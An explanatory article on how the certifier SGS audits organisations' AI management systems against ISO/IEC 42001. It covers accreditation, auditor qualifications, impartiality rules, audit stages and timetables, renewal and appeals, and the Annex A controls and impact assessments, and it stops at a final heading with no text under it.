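# How SGS audits AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001

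## SGS, its accreditation and its auditors

SGS, a Swiss testing, inspection and certification company, issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to attest that an organisation's AI management system (AIMS) meets the requirements of that international standard. An AIMS consists of the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. The certificate covers the management system, not individual AI products.

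SGS (Société Générale de Surveillance) was founded in 1878 and is listed on the Swiss stock exchange. It reports about 99,500 staff in 115 countries, most of whom do not work on AI. Its "digital trust" division handles ISO/IEC 42001, along with information security and business continuity. In a set of slides titled *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and AI Security*, Cichocki (2025), SGS's product manager for AI assurance, put the number of digital trust experts at over 500 but did not say how many of them audit AI management systems.

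The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation must meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which cover understanding its context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. These clauses follow the plan-do-check-act cycle common to management standards, in which an organisation sets objectives and assesses risks, carries out its plans, measures the results and corrects what went wrong. Annex A lists AI-specific controls, which the organisation compares with its own and may leave out if it can justify doing so.

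### Who checks the checker

ISO and IEC write standards but do not certify organisations. An organisation that wants a certificate builds its management system and then hires a certification body, in this case SGS, whose auditors examine the system. SGS decides whether to grant the certificate and cannot delegate that decision.

Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies such as SGS and authorise them to certify against named standards. They include the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, the Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC), the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB). They use two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general rules for certifying management systems, including those for quality, the environment and AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements these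 with rules specific to AI management systems, on matters such as auditor competence and audit time (ISO, 2025).

These levels are not fully separate, because certifiers can help write the rules for certifiers. According to Cichocki's slides, SGS experts sit in working groups of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI that prepared ISO/IEC 42006. The slides do not specify which documents those experts worked on. Their presence is normal, since committees of this kind need people who have run audits.

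An assessment for accreditation starts with a review of the certifier's documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), for example, is a long checklist that reproduces the clauses of both rulebooks. The certifier writes down where its own procedures meet each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark yes or no. The clauses include requirements on impartiality, personnel records, the handling of complaints, and insurance in proportion to the turnover of the certifier's clients. Assessors also visit the certifier's offices to check that the files match the procedures, and they watch its auditors at work on real audits. In September 2025 UKAS was carrying out such witnessed assessments for ISO/IEC 42001 in Britain, the United States, China and India. Witnessing is probably the most informative part, since a certifier can write an excellent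 procedure and still send a weak auditor. However, the accreditation body sees only a few audits and infers the quality of the rest from them.

Accreditation bodies can take back accreditation for individual standards. ANAB's published suspensions include SGS's accreditation for two aerospace quality standards, AS9100 and AS9120, from 30 August to 21 November 2024. ANAB lists both suspensions as voluntary. They are relevant to AI audits only because they show that SGS's accreditation for one standard can lapse while the others continue.

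A company can audit against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue certificates without being accredited. The audit may be good, but no outside body has checked the certifier's competence and impartiality, and the certificate falls outside the international system of mutual recognition. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has overseen that system since 1 January 2026. NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) explains that it took over the arrangements of two older bodies. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) recommends a model clause for laws and procurement documents that would accept only certificates from bodies with a recognised accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope". A buyer who adopts that clause has to reject a certificate from an unaccredited body, even if the audit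 was careful.

Recognition for AI management systems is recent. The *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025) from APAC, the Asia-Pacific association of accreditation bodies, shows that India's accreditation board, NABCB, gained it on 12 August 2025. NABCB had belonged to the arrangement for management systems in general since 2002.

### Certificates and accreditations since 2023

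On 9 October 2023, two months before ISO and IEC published the standard, SGS (2023) announced its first certificate, issued to the construction-monitoring company AI Clearing against the final draft. In July 2024, SGS's *Issuing China's First ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2024) announced a certificate for OrionStar Robotics, which was also SGS's first in Asia. Neither announcement mentions an accreditation body.

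The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) dated its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) 17 February 2025. Four days later, SGS announced a SAC-accredited certificate for Changi Airport Group, covering five applications that included a product recommender, a generative AI search function and an estimate of passenger transfers. Four days is too short for such an audit, so SGS must have done most of the work before the programme's public launch. SGS's *Confirming Changi Airport's Dedication to Safe and Secure AI with First-Ever Accredited* (2025) calls this the company's first accredited certificate under the standard, so the AI Clearing and OrionStar certificates were unaccredited when SGS issued them.

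SGS announced its next accreditation, from the American body ANAB, on 29 April 2025 in *New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001* (2025). By June SGS was using it to certify Brookcourt Solutions, a British cybersecurity company, when the British accreditation body, UKAS, had not yet accredited anyone for ISO/IEC 42001.

There is no public sign that SGS later reissued the early certificates under accreditation. Its later announcements still count AI Clearing and OrionStar among the company's firsts and do not mention a reissue. Cichocki's slides of May 2025 list six clients without marking which certificates are accredited. If AI Clearing's certificate had the usual three-year term, it came up for renewal in October 2026, which would have been the natural time to change its status. Anyone who relies on one of these certificates can ask SGS for the certification's status, which ISO/IEC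 17021-1 requires it to disclose on request.

SGS's service page, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, listed only ANAB and SAC as accreditation bodies in August 2026. UKAS is the obvious candidate for a third. In September 2025, it named seven certifiers that were close to accreditation, not including SGS, and mentioned twelve other applicants without naming them. SGS may well be one of the twelve. UKAS then gave its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation to the British certifier BSI, and its page *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* now describes the pilot as finished and applications as open. Until UKAS or SGS says otherwise, it is safest to assume that SGS has two accreditations.

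It is harder to establish which SGS companies hold them, because both announcements use only the name "SGS". UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2024) for SGS United Kingdom Limited, which predates any UKAS accreditation for AI, covers nine management standards and lists sixteen offices, only four of which have a tick for information security. "SGS is accredited" is therefore imprecise unless it specifies the company, office and standard. The certificate has to show the issuer's name and address, and a careful customer would look up that issuer, for that standard, in the accreditation body's register.

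Both accreditations predate the publication of ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. ANAB now lists that standard among its requirements, along with a rule of its own. The audits behind the Changi and Brookcourt certificates took place before the standard was published, under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and whatever further criteria the two accreditation bodies were using at the time, possibly including a draft of ISO/IEC 42006.

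### What an auditor has to know

The minimum qualifications below come from ISO/IEC 42006, and the general rules for technical experts come from ISO/IEC 17021-1. Both apply to every certifier accredited under the two standards, but SGS can require more.

| Role | Minimum qualification |
|---|---|
| Auditor | University-level education or equivalent training; four years' full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems; 24 hours of training that includes AIMS audits and audit management; ten audit days, or three management system audits, in the last five years under a more experienced auditor |
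| Team leader | The same, plus an active part in all stages of three management system audits, under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits |
| Reviewer of the audit report | The same education, work experience, training and audit experience as an auditor |
| Person who takes the decision, if someone else reviews the report | More general knowledge; the work, training and audit thresholds need not apply |
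| Technical expert | No fixed number of years; an outside expert must agree in writing to rules on confidentiality and impartiality and disclose any ties to the client |

Each auditor needs a grasp of AI, of auditing and of ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Knowledge of all the controls in Annex A, impact assessment, bias and data quality, software development, and the algorithms and methods of machine learning may be spread across the team. Together, the team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. If the team lacks technical knowledge, the certifier brings in an expert to advise it. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) gives the example of an AI model built for oncology, which differs enough from a generic one to affect who should be on the team.

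One year of work related to AI systems is not much, and the four years before it may have been spent entirely on data protection. An experienced information security auditor who has spent a year around an AI project could qualify without ever having trained a model. The requirement to keep one's knowledge current sets no number of hours, which is a weakness in a field that changes so quickly. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, audits of information security systems under ISO/IEC 27001 can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits in a team leader's record. A rule like this was unavoidable, since hardly anyone had led three AI audits in 2025. For now, though, a client may get a team leader whose experience is mostly in information security, and could reasonably ask about it.

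A certifier may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another firm. It may hire individual freelancers, which the rules do not treat as outsourcing, so an SGS auditor is not necessarily an SGS employee.

SGS also sells a course for lead auditors, though it is not the route into this work. PECB, a training and personnel certification company, developed the course. According to SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, it takes five days with a tutor or 16 hours of self-study and ends in an exam. Candidates can then apply to PECB for a credential as a provisional auditor, auditor, lead auditor or senior lead auditor. PECB sets separate requirements for each credential.

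The course can satisfy only one requirement in the table, the 24 hours of training. The five taught days should be enough, but a candidate who takes the 16-hour self-study version would need eight more hours of training. The degree, the years of work and the supervised audits have to come from elsewhere. A candidate who meets every requirement still cannot audit for SGS until SGS authorises them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to authorise each auditor itself, and only after a competent evaluator has watched that person conduct an audit. SGS can consider a PECB credential as evidence. The credential is also useful to people who do not plan to work for a certifier, such as those who run internal audits at companies SGS will later visit.

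### Selling the course, the gap assessment and the certificate

In October 2025 SGS advertised training, a gap assessment and certification as successive steps that a client could take with one partner to reach compliance. A gap assessment is an optional review before certification that compares an organisation's practice with the standard and lists what is missing. If the same company teaches a client the requirements, points out the gaps and then judges whether the client has closed them, it risks assessing its own work.

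The main safeguard is a ban on consultancy. IAS's *Section 3* (2016), a set of training slides from an American accreditation body, reproduces ISO/IEC 17021-1's definition of consultancy as participation in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system. This includes writing a client's manuals or procedures and giving specific advice or solutions. A certification body, the rest of its legal entity and any entity under its organisational control may not offer consultancy to anyone. The certification body may not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies either. For AI clients, ISO/IEC 42006 also rules out consulting on information security, data protection and risk management, so SGS could not serve as outside data protection officer to a company whose AI management system it certifies.

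Several two-year waiting periods supplement the ban. If a related body outside the certifier's control has advised the client, the certifier should wait two years before certifying that client. An auditor who has personally advised the client should stay away from its audits for the same time. These periods are weaker than the ban because the text describes each as a "recognized mitigation" of a threat, which leaves room for other mitigations. For a group made up of many national companies, how these rules apply depends largely on which companies count as related and which as controlled. European Accreditation's *FAQ* discusses this issue, including whether a certifier and a consultancy are marketing themselves together if they share part of a group name.

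SGS may provide training if the course is open to the public and the trainer gives only generic information. Its lead auditor course appears to meet both conditions. A course that SGS ran in-house for one company and tailored to it would not be exempt if SGS then certified that company.

SGS's gap assessment is less clearly allowed. ISO/IEC 42006 permits work before the audit only if its sole purpose is to determine the audit's scope and the client's readiness. The certifier may not recommend specific solutions or use this work to justify a shorter certification audit. It also may not avoid the ban on internal audits by calling one an "inspection, assessment or similar". On its service page, SGS offers to evaluate a client's system against the requirements and identify strengths and areas for improvement, and says this helps the client to "prioritize actions, reduce risks and accelerate your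 path to certification".

SGS's staff are checking readiness if they only tell a client that it has no procedure for impact assessments, but they are giving advice if they also say what the procedure should contain and which gap to close first. The sales copy is consistent with either and doesn't show what the staff actually do. But it promises that the assessment will set priorities, so a strict assessor from ANAB or SAC would have grounds to ask how readiness can be its sole purpose.

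In the cases that clients and SGS have made public, a firm other than SGS gave the advice, as the rules intend. Brookcourt spent nine months on its certification, with Xcina Consulting leading the work and SGS carrying out the audit, according to SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Ensures Ethical AI with ISO/IEC 42001* (2025). Cedars Digital (2026), a Singapore company, named Deloitte as its adviser and SGS as its certifier. However, the Brookcourt article lists the manager of SGS's "Consultants Connect Scheme" as its contact. A certifier may deal with consultants, but it may not market its services as linked with theirs, or suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular one. Whether the scheme stays within that limit depends on what SGS tells its members and their clients, which can't be determined from the name alone.

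These rules all separate advice from judgement, but SGS is still paid for both, and it would presumably rather not fail a client that has bought its course and gap assessment. The audit fee alone raises the same worry with any certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes the certifier responsible for managing this pressure. SGS has to identify threats to its impartiality (the standard lists training, marketing and sales commissions among them), consult a balanced group of interested parties about them, and document the risk that remains. SGS's own top management then reviews whether that risk is acceptable, and the accreditation body checks that SGS has this process and follows it.

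## From application to certificate and renewal

SGS (2023) describes the route to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a flyer. The client asks for a quotation, can buy training and a gap assessment, passes a Stage 1 and a Stage 2 audit, receives the certificate and then has regular surveillance visits. The flyer covers each step in a line or two and gives no deadlines.

The details below come from the general rules of individual SGS companies. SGS's *Règlement de certification de Systèmes de Management*, the rules of its French certification body (LS0105 v25, August 2025), covers management systems of all kinds. It has special clauses for food safety, aerospace, nuclear suppliers and health data but does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. SGS's two known accreditations for that standard are American and Singaporean, so an AI client may well sign with another SGS company on different terms. The deadlines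 below are the French ones unless another source is given. SGS's *Codes of Practice (SSC NL)*, the Dutch equivalent, differs in several places.

### Application and quotation

The client fills in a questionnaire about its structure, or SGS's sales staff fill it in during an interview. The client also supplies an organisation chart, a sales brochure, its website address and a description of its management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the client to name any consultant who worked on the management system. The sales team checks for conflicts of interest and draws up an offer. Once the client returns the signed offer and any payment due, SGS appoints an audit team and proposes dates, ideally at least six weeks ahead. The client has eight working days to object to an auditor, giving reasons, after which SGS treats the team as accepted.

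SGS can decline an application, but it must explain why. Under an AI-specific rule in ISO/IEC 42006, which NABCB reproduces in its checklist, SGS must also ask before the audit whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how its controls work. If SGS decides it cannot audit the system properly without that material, the audit cannot take place until the client grants access.

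### How SGS sets the audit time

Certifiers measure an audit in auditor days, which they calculate using the rules in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006. The contents list of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), outlines the method. The certifier counts the people under the client's control who are involved in the AI life cycle, uses that count to set a baseline number of days, and then adjusts the baseline. Separate rules cover surveillance, renewal and clients with several sites.

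The free previews of the standard omit the figures, but Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* has a table of auditor days that the firm attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. The page is undated, so the numbers may come from a draft. These are four of its eight rows:

| People working on AI | Producer | Developer or provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
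| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

A "producer" here is responsible for the whole life cycle of an AI product, from design to deployment. Contractors count toward the headcount, and part-time work counts in proportion, so twenty people who each spend half their time on AI count as ten. A producer with 30 full-time people on AI would start from 8.5 audit days.

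NSAI, an Irish certifier, says it then scores the client on factors such as regulated sectors, complex AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses and reliance on third parties, and raises or lowers the baseline by a percentage. NSAI does not publish the percentages. They matter because headcount is a crude measure of how much there is to audit. A team of ten has a baseline of five days even if it runs a system that affects millions of people.

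The total must include time for writing the report and for the audit team's discussions, but not travel. SGS can divide the days among several auditors but cannot reduce the total by doing so. If the auditors find a much larger workforce than the calculation assumed, SGS orders a follow-up audit, so a client gains little by understating its headcount. SGS does not publish its calculations for ISO/IEC 42001, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to record the audit's duration and the justification, and a client can reasonably ask to see both.

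### The optional gap assessment

SGS offers the gap assessment once the client has a management system in place. SGS staff evaluate the client's governance structure, integration of risk management, documentation practices and readiness for an audit, according to the company's *AI Assurance Gap Analysis*. The client receives a report listing nonconformities (requirements it does not meet) and opportunities for improvement. SGS sells similar reviews against the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute.

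The report has no formal effect on certification, and a client can skip the assessment or ignore its findings. SGS also promises "clear recommendations", which adds to the doubt about whether the service complies with the ban on advice.

### Stage 1

In Stage 1 the lead auditor finds out whether the management system is far enough along for a full audit. SGS's French regulations list what the auditor reviews:

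- the scope of the system and any exclusions
- whether the client has a policy, objectives and indicators that it follows
- whether it carries out internal audits
- whether top management has reviewed the system
- whether it has rules for managing documents

These are mostly checks that something exists. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must also obtain the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and understand the system's design, including the client's risk assessment and AI policy, well enough to plan Stage 2. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a competitor's guide for clients, says that the Stage 1 visit usually lasts two days. SGS gives no figure. Its French body can carry out Stage 1 remotely for information security and related standards, which may well include the AI standard, but ISO/IEC 42006 permits remote auditing only after a documented risk analysis.

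Stage 1 produces a written report, and SGS must tell the client about any concerns that could become nonconformities in Stage 2. SGS must review the report before going ahead with Stage 2. ISO/IEC 42006 suggests but does not require a reviewer from outside the audit team, whereas LRQA confirms Stage 2 only after an independent review.

If the auditor finds serious problems, Stage 2 can't begin until the client has resolved them. A client that had never carried out an internal audit, for example, would probably have to do one first. If the problems are still unresolved six months after the last day of Stage 1, SGS has to repeat Stage 1. The French text says the client pays for the repeat, but SGS's English translation omits this.

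### Stage 2

Stage 2 tests whether the system meets all the standard's requirements and whether the client follows its own policies and procedures. At least seven calendar days ahead, the lead auditor sends a plan listing the subjects, the people to interview and the time slots.

After an opening meeting, the auditors interview staff, observe work and examine documents and records. Suppose a client's policy requires a manager to approve each new model before release. An auditor can read the policy, ask an engineer how the last model was released and look for the manager's signature. If the engineer has never heard of the rule, or the signature is dated a week after the release, the client has not put the policy into practice.

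The auditors see only a sample, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client this at the closing meeting. LRQA warns its clients that an area without findings may still have problems. For the producer with 30 people, a two-day Stage 1 by one auditor would leave about six and a half days for everything else, including the report.

At the closing meeting, the lead auditor presents the conclusions and any nonconformities, and the client receives a provisional report within seven days. The auditors must not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. If the client disputes a finding and cannot resolve it with the auditors, they record the disagreement and refer it to SGS. An audit can end early if its objectives cannot be met or the auditors find evidence of an immediate and significant risk.

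### Nonconformities and the decision

SGS defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and so significantly reduces confidence in it. A minor nonconformity does neither. The line between them is a matter of judgement. Under LRQA's more concrete definition, the absence of a whole element of the system is major. By that definition, a client that had never assessed the impact of its AI systems would have a major nonconformity, while one that had completed nine of ten assessments would probably have a minor one.

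For a major nonconformity, the client has 30 calendar days from the last day of the audit to send the lead auditor an action plan that identifies the causes, any immediate corrections and the corrective actions. The lead auditor must do a follow-up audit, on site or by examining documents, within 90 days of the audit's last day. If SGS cannot verify the fix within six months of the end of Stage 2, it must repeat all of Stage 2. A major nonconformity at one site blocks certification for all the client's sites, and the client cannot avoid this by dropping that site from the scope.

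For a minor nonconformity, the client must also submit a corrective action plan within 30 days, or 90 if the lead auditor considers that necessary. The auditor must approve the plan before SGS can certify, but checks the result only at the next audit. If the client has taken no corrective action by then, the nonconformity becomes major.

Under its codes for the Netherlands, SGS sets a time limit in each case rather than a fixed number of days. It then repeats only the necessary parts of the assessment, at the client's expense. A client that misses the limit may have to pay for a complete new assessment.

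The lead auditor recommends a decision, but SGS makes it. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the people who decide cannot have carried out the audit. Before they decide, SGS must verify the fix for every major nonconformity and accept the client's plan for fixing every minor one. If its technical reviewers cannot confirm the audit team's recommendation, SGS can order a follow-up audit. SGS's Dutch company can also withhold the certificate until the client has paid in full.

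### A worked timetable

Suppose that Stage 2 ends on 6 March 2026 with one major nonconformity, and that SGS verifies the fix and grants the certificate on 15 June. The French rules then give these dates:

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2026 | Action plan due | 30 days after Stage 2 |
| 4 June 2026 | Follow-up audit due | 90 days after Stage 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | Certificate begins | Date of SGS's decision |
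| 6 September 2026 | Limit for verifying the fix, had it taken longer | Six months after Stage 2 |
| 6 March 2027 | First surveillance audit due | 12 months after Stage 2 |
| During 2028 | Second surveillance audit | Once per calendar year |
| 14 June 2029 | Certificate expires | Three years, counting the first day |
| 15 June 2029 | Renewed certificate begins, if SGS has decided in time | Day after expiry |
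| 14 December 2029 | Last date for restoring a lapsed certificate without a new Stage 2 | Six months after expiry |

The deadline for the first surveillance audit is counted from the end of Stage 2 rather than from the start of the certificate, so this client's next audit is due less than nine months after the decision. In exceptional circumstances, SGS can approve a delay until 12 months after the certificate begins, in this case mid-June 2027. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the same outer limit for all certifiers.

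### Surveillance and extra audits

In a surveillance audit, the lead auditor examines the client's internal audits, management reviews, policy, objectives, complaints and changes, and checks how the client advertises its certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires SGS to adapt the surveillance programme to the risks of the client's AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts a surveillance audit at a third of the initial audit time, which for the producer with 30 people would be just under three days. LRQA normally visits every six months, twice as often as the French SGS rules require.

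The review of the result is also lighter. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier can maintain a certificate on the lead auditor's positive conclusion alone, provided that it refers serious problems to someone else and has competent staff monitor the auditors' reports.

Between audits, SGS depends largely on what the client tells it. The client must promptly report changes in ownership, key staff, sites or scope, and major changes to the management system and its processes. SGS may respond with a new audit or a longer one, and it can suspend a client that fails to report changes. These requirements come from general rules that do not mention AI models, so the client has to judge whether replacing a model counts as a major change. A company could plausibly replace the model behind its main product in April without the auditor finding out until the following March.

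SGS can order an additional audit after a complaint about the client, or when it learns of a serious incident, a severe breach of the law or legal action involving the certified activities. It decides case by case and does not have to audit after every incident. The client agrees in advance to accept an audit prompted by a complaint, and SGS can suspend and then withdraw the certificate if it cannot carry one out. Under the Dutch codes, SGS can also make unannounced visits, and the client must keep a register of customer complaints and of safety-related incidents reported by users or enforcing authorities.

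### Renewal

A renewal audit covers the whole management system again and considers its performance over the previous three years. It does not usually include a Stage 1 unless the system has changed significantly.

In the example, the best time for the renewal audit is between 14 December 2028 and 14 March 2029. An earlier audit counts as an early renewal, and the new three-year period starts on the date of the decision, so the client loses the time left on the old certificate. After 14 March, less than three months before expiry, SGS may shorten the 30 days allowed for an action plan, because the client must fix any major nonconformity before the certificate expires. From mid-April, SGS considers the audit late and may not reach a decision in time.

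If SGS has not decided on renewal by 14 June 2029, the certificate lapses and the client must stop advertising it. SGS can still renew it within the next six months, but the new certificate keeps the old cycle. A certificate renewed on 1 October 2029 would expire on 14 June 2032, three and a half months short of three years. The Dutch codes make the client solely responsible for applying in time.

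### Suspension, withdrawal and appeals

SGS can suspend a certificate for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as the client refusing an audit, missing a surveillance deadline, misusing the certification mark, ignoring SGS's letters or leaving an invoice unpaid after a reminder. It can also suspend a certificate over an unresolved major nonconformity. During suspension, the certification is invalid and the client may not advertise it. The French rules limit suspension to six months, while the Dutch codes specify only "a limited period".

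SGS can withdraw the certificate if the client has not resolved the problem by then. It can also withdraw it if the client goes into liquidation, ends the contract or refuses to admit observers from the accreditation body. The Dutch codes have a separate category, cancellation, for clients that go out of business or choose not to renew, so a cancelled certificate need not mean that the client failed an audit.

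A client can appeal against audit findings, a suspension or a withdrawal. In France, its written notice must reach SGS by registered letter within eight calendar days of the notification. New decision-makers examine the case, and the client then has eight days to appeal once more. In the Netherlands, the client has seven days to give notice and 14 to return a form with its evidence, and a committee then makes a final decision. SGS's original decision normally stands during the appeal, and a client that wins cannot recover its costs from SGS under either set of rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires that the people who handle an appeal took no part in the audit or the decision, but they still work on SGS's behalf.

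### AI Clearing's six months

The only ISO/IEC 42001 audit that SGS has described at any length is its first, of AI Clearing. In a case study, SGS calls it a "six-month audit process". The first certificate referred to the final draft of the standard, so SGS carried out a follow-up assessment after the standard was published, then certified the company against the final version. The case study does not give dates for the six months or make clear whether they include the follow-up.

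AI Clearing probably spent most of the six months preparing, waiting or making corrections, since even the largest clients in Sensiba's table, with up to 175 people in several roles, start from only 17.5 auditor days. The case study doesn't include the number of auditor days or the dates of the two stages, so the time spent on each activity is unknown.

In the case study, Michael Mazur, the company's chief executive, lists four strengths: good handling of documentation, competence in AI development, mature processes for managing AI, and a management system that integrates AI with quality, information security and workplace safety. He also says that the audit helped the company improve its system, which suggests that the auditors found something to improve. The case study does not state whether they found any nonconformities, major or minor.

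That silence is normal, since certifiers must keep audit findings confidential unless the client agrees to disclose them. According to SGS's French regulations, a certified aerospace supplier must give customers its audit report on request, unless the report contains commercially sensitive information. The regulations contain no such duty for management systems in general, so a customer who wants to know what SGS found at AI Clearing would have to ask AI Clearing, which is free to refuse.

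## What the auditors examine, and how audits are combined

SGS keeps its audit findings confidential, but anyone can read the requirements it audits against. India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full international text. Unless another source is given, the requirements below come from that text and apply to every certifier's clients. SGS has published little about how its auditors check them.

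*CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposed method for recording audit evidence, divides the standard's requirements into 159 audit questions. Many would be familiar from any management system audit. The AI-specific questions centre on four documents: the AI system impact assessment, the AI risk assessment, the risk treatment plan and the statement of applicability.

### How the four documents fit together

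The impact assessment describes how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment, which also covers consequences for the organisation itself. As part of the risk assessment, the organisation estimates how likely each risk is, compares the risk with the level it has decided to accept, and ranks the risks that need treatment.

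The organisation then chooses controls for those risks and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. The statement of applicability lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or leaving out controls. The treatment plan sets out how the organisation will deal with the risks. Management must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

An auditor can follow these links in either direction. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) gives an example from lending, in which a test finds that the ratio of two groups' approval rates is 0.65, below the required 0.80. An auditor can trace the failed test back to a treatment (reweighting by group), a risk (gender discrimination in credit approval), an objective and a policy. If a serious risk has no treatment, or nobody can explain which risk a control addresses, the auditor has found a broken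 link.

Not every risk needs a new control. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's models, accepted one marginal risk and relied on OpenAI's indemnity to transfer some of the risk of copyright litigation. StackAware reduced the risk of leaking sensitive data by requiring staff to opt out of model training wherever possible.

### The 38 controls in Annex A

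The standard does not list the evidence for each control, and SGS does not appear to have published a list either. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative and draw mostly on Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls.

| Area | Controls | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its last review, and a check of which other policies it affects |
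| Internal organisation | 2 | Named people responsible for risk and human oversight; a way for staff to report concerns, and how the organisation handled past reports |
| Resources | 5 | An inventory of each system's data, tools, computing resources and staff, with evidence of staff competence |
| Impact assessment | 4 | The procedure, completed assessments for individuals and society, and the period for keeping them |
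| Life cycle | 9 | Requirements, design records, test results, release approvals, monitoring reports, technical documentation and event logs |
| Data | 5 | Where the data came from, the quality criteria, the results of quality checks, and the reasons for preparing the data in a certain way |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User instructions, a channel for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents |
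| Use | 3 | Rules for approving AI tools, objectives for responsible use, and logs showing that staff use a system as intended |
| Third parties | 3 | A division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers, supplier evaluations, and a record of customers' needs |

Most of these controls require a process or a document, not a level of performance. For example, the organisation must define how it tests a system, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. Annex B suggests that an organisation could set its own target for the F1 score, a measure that reflects both false alarms and missed cases. It also suggests considering how well non-AI processes perform. The organisation must consider the guidance in Annex B but does not have to follow it or justify departing from it.

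### Leaving controls out and adding others

An organisation can leave out a control if, for example, its risk assessment shows the control is unnecessary. It can do this for one AI system and keep the control for others.

Sources differ on whether Annex A adds requirements for certification. The article *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), by an auditor at the certifier Schellman, counts compliance with the annex's 38 controls among the certification requirements. *CEDAR-42001* treats the annex as adding no conformity requirements. The text of the standard is closer to the second view, but an organisation must implement any control it has decided is necessary, and an auditor can raise a nonconformity if it has not. StackAware applied all the Annex A controls, which may be simpler for a small company than defending each exclusion.

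Excluding all four impact assessment controls would achieve very little, because clauses 6 and 8 separately require a company to assess impacts. An auditor may also find that the facts contradict a company's reason for an exclusion. For example, a company might leave out the supplier control on the grounds that it builds everything itself, even though its model runs on a rented cloud server.

An organisation may also need controls from outside Annex A. The annex has no specific control for encryption or for restricting access to computers, so a company would normally take these from ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Cichocki's slides for SGS recommend controls "not only from Annex A". Their considerations for adopters include a highly secure data centre, professional suppliers that monitor infrastructure security, and employees' consent to be questioned after a data leak.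 They also mention partly automated tests, with people involved, of a model's performance, transparency, fairness and security before deployment.

### The AI system impact assessment

An impact assessment must cover the consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must take account of the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions where the system operates. Annex B suggests considering people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights, as well as wider effects, such as those on employment, elections and the environment. The assessment can include benefits. The organisation should pay attention to groups with particular needs, such as children, elderly people and workers.

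The risk assessment covers some of the same harms as the impact assessment, but the company uses it to identify what could help or hinder its AI objectives, judge how likely that is, and decide what to treat first. The impact assessment starts with the people affected. A company might regard a few wrongly rejected loan applications as a small business risk, while its impact assessment records that each applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. The standard requires the company to consider that finding when it assesses its risks, but the company decides how much weight to give it.

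The organisation must repeat its risk and impact assessments at intervals it sets itself. It must also repeat the risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur", and the impact assessment when they "are proposed to occur". Read literally, this means the impact assessment should come before a planned change, so an assessment dated a month after launch is a warning sign. An unplanned change, such as a gradual fall in accuracy as the incoming data changes, triggers a new risk assessment but not necessarily a new impact assessment, although it would be wise to repeat both.

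*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) states that the standard requires an impact assessment where a system has a high potential impact. The clauses contain no such threshold, but Annex B lets the organisation define when an assessment is needed, based on factors such as the system's purpose, level of automation and data sensitivity. An auditor should therefore check the systems that the organisation decided not to assess, as well as the completed assessments.

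ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detailed guidance on when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it, how to set thresholds for sensitive uses, and how to document a system's data, model, setting, benefits and harms. It also includes an example template. An organisation can meet ISO/IEC 42001 without following this guidance, since it adds no requirements. SGS includes ISO/IEC 42005 in its AI gap analysis service, along with ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management.

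### What the auditor judges

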